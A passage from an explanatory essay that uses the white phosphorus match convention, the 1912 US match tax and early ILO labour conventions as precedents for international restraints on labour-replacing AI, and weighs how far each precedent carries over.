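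The import ban protected members' factories at home and gave other exporters a reason to change. Suppose a factory earns 10 cents a box with white phosphorus, and the safer chemical costs 5 cents more. In treaty countries every seller has this extra cost, so the price covers it and the factory still earns 10 cents. Elsewhere it must match the price of poisonous matches and earns only 5 cents. If treaty countries buy a share *s* of its matches, its average profit per box is:

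- with the safer chemical, 10*s* + 5(1 − *s*)
- with white phosphorus, 10(1 − *s*), because it loses all sales in treaty countries

The factory does better with the safer chemical once *s* is above one-third. A treaty can therefore change production in non-member countries, as long as its members buy enough matches. This incentive disappears if a factory can cheaply make safe matches for treaty countries and poisonous ones for everyone else.

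Britain had refused to sign in 1906, but it passed its own ban and joined the convention on December 28, 1908, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909) records. The United States never joined. Many lawyers doubted that Congress could regulate factory conditions, which were then a matter for the states, and a state that acted alone risked losing its factories to its neighbors. Congress used its power to tax instead.

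The White Phosphorus Match Act of April 1912 taxed white phosphorus matches at 2 cents per hundred from July 1913. The tax on a box of 500 was 10 cents, about twice the box's usual price. The act also banned imports of the matches from January 1913 and exports from January 1914. The Diamond Match Company had given up its American patent on the safer chemical in 1911 so that its competitors could switch too. The tax was high enough to end production, so, like the AI tax of 91 in the earlier example, it changed what companies did but raised almost no money.

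### The International Labour Organization's founding argument

The governments that founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 wrote the manufacturers' fear of foreign competition into its constitution. The preamble states that any nation's failure to adopt humane labor conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. On this view, competition gives each country an interest in other countries' labor standards, and countries can raise standards more easily if they act together.

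On November 28, 1919, the International Labour Organisation's first conference adopted *R006* (1919), which recommended that all members join the Bern Convention on phosphorus in matches. Ten countries had ratified the convention by the First World War, and 13 more followed the recommendation by March 1924, including China, India and Japan, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924).

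Countries that later joined the convention prohibiting the use of white phosphorus had five years to comply. China joined in December 1923, and the convention took effect there in December 1928, according to *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Argentina and Chile did not join until 1936.

The match case only partly supports the ILO's argument. Low standards abroad did delay action, as Belgium's late accession in 1922 and the debates over Japan suggest. But Finland and Denmark kept their bans for some 40 years without a treaty, and the treaty's first members succeeded without Japan. A country with low standards may therefore delay bans elsewhere without being able to prevent them.

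The same conference in Bern also produced a convention against night work for women. According to EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women*, the convention was limited at first but encouraged later reforms, and the Treaty of Versailles reaffirmed its principles. Again, countries agreed on a minimum standard without agreeing on labor policy in general.

### How far the cases resemble AI

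The match treaty is the most encouraging precedent for a joint restraint, but it required much less of its members. Factories could switch to another chemical at a modest cost and keep making the same product with much the same workforce. Companies have no such substitute for labor-replacing AI, because the alternative is to keep employing people, which is the expense they want to avoid. A factory that broke the rules in the match example saved 5 cents a box, while a company that broke them in the earlier service example would cut its costs from 100 to 10.

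A government could also test imported matches for white phosphorus, just as it can test beef for hormones. Foreign pig farms are harder to check, but inspectors can visit a farm and see whether it has stalls. Officials could learn little about a loom from the ribbon it wove, and they would have the same trouble with AI services. Distance and tolls let Saxony keep its ban for decades, but they would not slow an AI service delivered over a network.

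The older technologies also changed slowly. Basel's ribbon loom kept the same mechanics even after electrification, so apart from the customers a city lost, a ban cost it about the same from one decade to the next. The Bern Convention took more than five years to come into force, and new members then had five more. That delay was acceptable for a chemical whose uses and dangers hardly changed. An AI treaty on the same schedule would apply to systems far cheaper and more capable than those its negotiators had discussed.

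AI is also a general-purpose technology, which many industries can use for many kinds of work. India's rule affected mainly one industry, and Britain's affected one kind of farm. Even so, India's limits on mills meant less cloth for customers and more small workshops with their own machines. A broad restraint on AI would create more opponents and more ways around it. A narrow restraint would be closer to these precedents but would protect fewer people.

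Of the six cases, the restrictions on India's mills and the ribbon loom are closest in motive to restrictions on labor-replacing AI. They suggest that import controls can preserve jobs in the home market for a generation, though perhaps not the intended jobs, and that rivals will take the export market. More recent measures involve technology more similar to AI but are narrower. For example, South Korea only reduced a tax credit for automation, and the American dockworkers' contract covers work that can't easily leave the ports.

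Three of the six restrictions are still in force, but this doesn't mean a restraint on AI has an even chance of lasting, because well-known cases are not a random sample. People remember the match treaty because it worked, the ribbon loom because the bans failed, and Japan's guns because Perrin told a good story about them. Rules that governments dropped after a few months left fewer traces, as did machines inventors abandoned because they expected a ban. Omitting the short-lived rules makes restraint look more durable than it is, but omitting the abandoned machines makes it look less effective, and nobody knows which matters more.
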